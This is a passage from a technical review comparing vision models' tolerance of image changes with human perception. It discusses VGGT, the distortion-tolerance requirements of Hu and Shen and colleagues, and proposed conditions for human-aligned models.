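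The researchers gave VGGT the three pictures in pairs and took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as its answer. On the same scale as before, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5% when the researchers compared its outputs for the three pictures without training a classifier on those outputs.

DINOv2-Large is also VGGT's encoder, and the paper describes it as frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed. If so, all the information VGGT receives about a shape comes through DINOv2's output, which must already contain what is needed for human-level accuracy. DINOv2's low score shows only that a simple comparison does not extract this information. Studies of VLMs on colour and counting likewise found information in the encoder that the rest of the model did not use.

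VGGT's confidence also predicts which trials people find hard. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how much more confident VGGT was in the matching pair than in the others. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least confident group and 92.5% in the most confident one. People also took longer on trials that VGGT solved in later layers. A trial counted as solved at the first layer where the right answer could be read out and after which it no longer changed. People took about 3.2 seconds on trials solved in the early layers and 4.2 seconds on those that needed the latest ones.

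The correlations are about 0.8 for both accuracy and response time, but they are between group averages, which hide most of the variation from trial to trial. After accounting for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between the layer and people's response times is only 0.16, apparently across individual trials, which explains about 2.5% of the remaining variation. The paper doesn't report whether VGGT and people choose the same wrong picture when both fail. It shows that similar trials are difficult for both, which might be because those trials are hard for any observer. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa make a similar point about response times, and add that VGGT has no eye movements and processes the pictures in a single pass.

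All four models learned from many views, but only VGGT reached human-level perception of shape. Something else about VGGT, such as its design, size or training data, must also matter, so the results don't support the researchers' further conclusion that learning from many views is enough.

VGGT's invariance would be the wrong kind for many other questions. Its confidence score is high when two pictures show the same physical surface, so it should treat two different spaniels as a mismatch, even though both are dogs. It also cannot answer questions in words. Its success suggests a way to train encoders for VLMs, but nobody seems to have shown that a VLM with such an encoder ignores changes of viewpoint as people do.

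### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

To judge whether a model is safe to use in a car, a developer needs a rule that the model can pass or fail. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's. To apply this rule, they measure how far a photograph can deteriorate before people make more mistakes.

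They first need a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives, with 1 for a perfect copy. The amount of change is

Δv = 1 − VIF,

so it runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (everything lost). Changes that are invisible or that improve the picture count as 0.

About 2,000 people then saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each showed a car. For each type of change, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs by varying amounts and had five people judge each one. They sorted the results by Δv and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. People tolerate changes up to that point. The table shows this limit for ImageNet photographs and, for four of the changes, for the tiny CIFAR-10 ones.

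| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |

To pass, a model must meet two conditions based on these limits. First, it must be at least as accurate on photographs altered within the tolerated range as on the originals. Second, it must keep its original answer as often within the tolerated range as it does after the slightest changes. For the second condition, the range ends where people's answers start to change, which sometimes differs from the limit in the table. Developers can check this condition on new images from a working camera because the images don't need labels.

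The researchers' example is ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise up to a Δv of 0.91. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions, a loss of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To be 95% confident that there is no loss, the upper end of the estimate must be zero or less. Here it is

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45,

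so ResNet-50 fails.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95% confidence. For the ImageNet models, this reflects the test more than the models. Because its standard deviation was 0.61, ResNet-50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones to pass. It was already right on 99.53% of the clean ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have been an improvement of only 0.47 points. The drops in accuracy are more informative. They were about half a point or less for the six ImageNet models, but between 0.8 and 8 points for the seven CIFAR-10 models.

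Even the small losses on ImageNet may be misleading. The test photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, in which only about 1% of the categories are cars. If the researchers did not balance the sample, a model that always answered "not a car" would have been right about 99% of the time. It would never change its answer, so it would lose no accuracy when the photographs deteriorated. The paper also gives an example of a model that passes the first condition by being right on a third of the originals and a third of the altered versions. Such a requirement therefore also needs a minimum accuracy on clean images.

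### How firm the human limits are

The human limit depends on how many people take part, because it is the point where a drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant. If people are right on 95% of the originals, accuracy has to fall by about 2.3 points to be significant with 250 answers at a given amount of distortion, but by only one point with 1,250 answers. A larger experiment would therefore set the human limit at a lower amount of distortion, and models would have to tolerate less to match it. It would be better to fix the size of the drop in advance, for example at five points.

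The short viewing time also makes the requirement more lenient. A driver usually has longer than 200 milliseconds to recognise a car in the frost, so would probably tolerate more frost than the experiment suggests.

The limits in the table also show that Δv is not a good measure of how hard a picture is for people. Their accuracy did not drop until blur had removed 98% of the information by this measure, but it dropped when colour jitter had removed only 48%. VIF is also unsuitable for changes such as rotation, which move the contents of an image without degrading them. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several other measures with people on such changes and on changes of colour, and found none that was invariant to the same changes as people.

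Measures of image quality cannot identify changes in meaning. A fifth leg may alter very little of a photograph, so a rule based on Δv alone would make the model ignore it.

### Testing the whole range of distortion

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method beyond the range that people tolerate. In its experiments, 7,718 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The test used 14 kinds of distortion, at strengths from no visible change to complete loss. ImageNet-C uses five fixed strengths per distortion, which cover only 33% to 59% of that range for the nine distortions the two tests share.

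The researchers plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for each model, then compared the two curves. One score shows how much of people's performance a model reaches:

1 − (area by which people are above the model) / (total area under people's curve).

The other shows how far the model exceeds people:

(area by which the model is above people) / (total area under the model's curve).

For example, suppose people are right 90% of the time up to a Δv of 0.8 and 30% of the time beyond it, while a model is right 80% and 50% of the time over the same ranges. The areas under their curves are nearly the same, at 0.78 for people and 0.74 for the model. But on the milder distortions, the area for people is larger by 0.08, so the model's first score is 1 − 0.08/0.78, or about 0.90. On the strongest distortions, the model's area is larger by 0.04, so its second score is 0.04/0.74, or about 0.05.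 Together, the two scores show that the model makes more mistakes than people on the milder distortions and fewer on the strongest ones.

The best models in the study showed this pattern with Gaussian noise. None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range, but the top three were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. The gap was largest for blur. A small amount of extra training on distorted photographs raised a standard ResNet-50's first score for glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, from 0.57 to 0.77. As with LAION-C, though, improvement after training on the test's own distortions does not show that a model will cope with others.

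People responded almost identically to four kinds of noise and similarly to five kinds of blur. The models, however, performed better under strong uniform noise than under strong Gaussian noise. If a model sees as people do, its curves should be similar for distortions that look similar to people, and experimenters can check this without choosing a threshold.

Shen and colleagues also compared how often people and models kept the same answer after a distortion. All the models did better than people when Gaussian noise was very slight, but the comparison is unfair. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so the human score comes from comparing one person's answer to the original with another person's answer to the noisy version. That score therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared with itself. The second pass condition in the 2022 study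 has the same weakness, since its participants also saw only one version of each photograph.

### Whether people are the right standard

Hu and colleagues treat human tolerance for distortion as a minimum that a model should meet or exceed. Shen and colleagues also count it in a model's favour when it does better than people. But a researcher who wants a model of human vision needs it to match human tolerance, so a model that recognises objects people cannot make out is as wrong as one that misses objects people can still recognise.

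Others doubt that people should be the standard. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who trained models to imitate people, warn that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so a technical system should perhaps not copy it perfectly. People who see an altered animal for a fifth of a second get the number of legs right only half the time, and a model should not learn to make the same mistake. Models can also recognise objects that are too distorted for most people to recognise, so making them fail where people do would make them more human-like but less useful.

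Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is what a word means, which people decide by how they use it. If nearly everyone who has time to look says that a picture no longer shows a dog, a model that still answers "dog" is wrong. The second is whether there is a dog behind the falling snow, and that doesn't depend on what people think. A model that detects the dog from cues that people miss is right, even if all of them see only snow.

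It makes sense to aim for models that match people when a change alters what an object is, and that do at least as well as people when a change only makes the object harder to see. Rotation, resizing and changes of viewpoint belong in the second group, unless the question is about the angle, size or viewpoint itself.

Relying on cues that people miss is still risky, because a cue can be accurate while new images resemble the training images and then fail without warning. The network that could use only tiny patches of an image, for example, did well on ordinary photographs but badly on repainted ones. A person looking at the image may not be able to tell that the cue has failed, because they don't see it. Developers who allow a model to rely on such cues need to test it under a wider range of conditions than a model that relies on the same cues as people.

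### What a human-aligned model would have to do

Suppose an experimenter alters a set of images by increasing amounts and asks people and a model the same question about each. Let h(*v*) be the share of people's answers that change when the images are altered at strength *v*, and m(*v*) the same share for the model. Each person should also judge some unaltered images twice, to show how often answers differ without any alteration. A model with human-aligned perception would have to meet three conditions.

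| Condition | What the experiment should find | What could pass this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore what people ignore | Where h(v) is close to 0, so is m(v) | A model that never changes its answer |
| Notice what people notice | Where h(v) is close to 1, so is m(v), and the new answers match people's | A model that reads every difference correctly but also reacts to harmless ones |
| Change its answer at similar strengths | h(v) and m(v) reach 50% at about the same strength | A model that changes its answer on the wrong images |

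The second condition includes the new answer because a model can detect a change and still give the wrong answer. For the third, the experimenter also has to check individual images, for instance with error consistency. Otherwise a model could fail earlier than people on half of the images and later on the other half, and still match them on average.

"About the same strength" should mean within the range found among people. If nine out of ten people stop using a new name for an altered object somewhere between levels 5 and 9, a model that stops at level 8 is within the human range, but one that stops at level 14 is not. Because people and models see the same series of images, the level numbers only have to put the images in order. The comparison therefore doesn't need a measure such as Δv, and it works for rotations and extra legs as well as blur.

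A model has to meet all three conditions with the same prompt. The rotation experiments showed that rewording a question can make a model answer "same" much more often without improving its ability to tell images apart. An experimenter who used one wording for harmless changes and another for meaningful ones could make a poor model appear to pass both tests.

The conditions also apply to one question at a time, so a model might meet them when it names animals but not when it counts their legs. Where human perception is a minimum standard, as with fog or heavy rain, the third condition requires only that the model not stop giving the right answer before people do.

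None of the three approaches has produced a model that meets all these conditions. VGGT comes close to meeting the first two, but only for changes of viewpoint and only when the task is to judge whether two pictures show the same object. Tür and colleagues' experiment with invented names comes closest to a full test. The models failed the third condition because they kept applying a name to altered objects after people had stopped.
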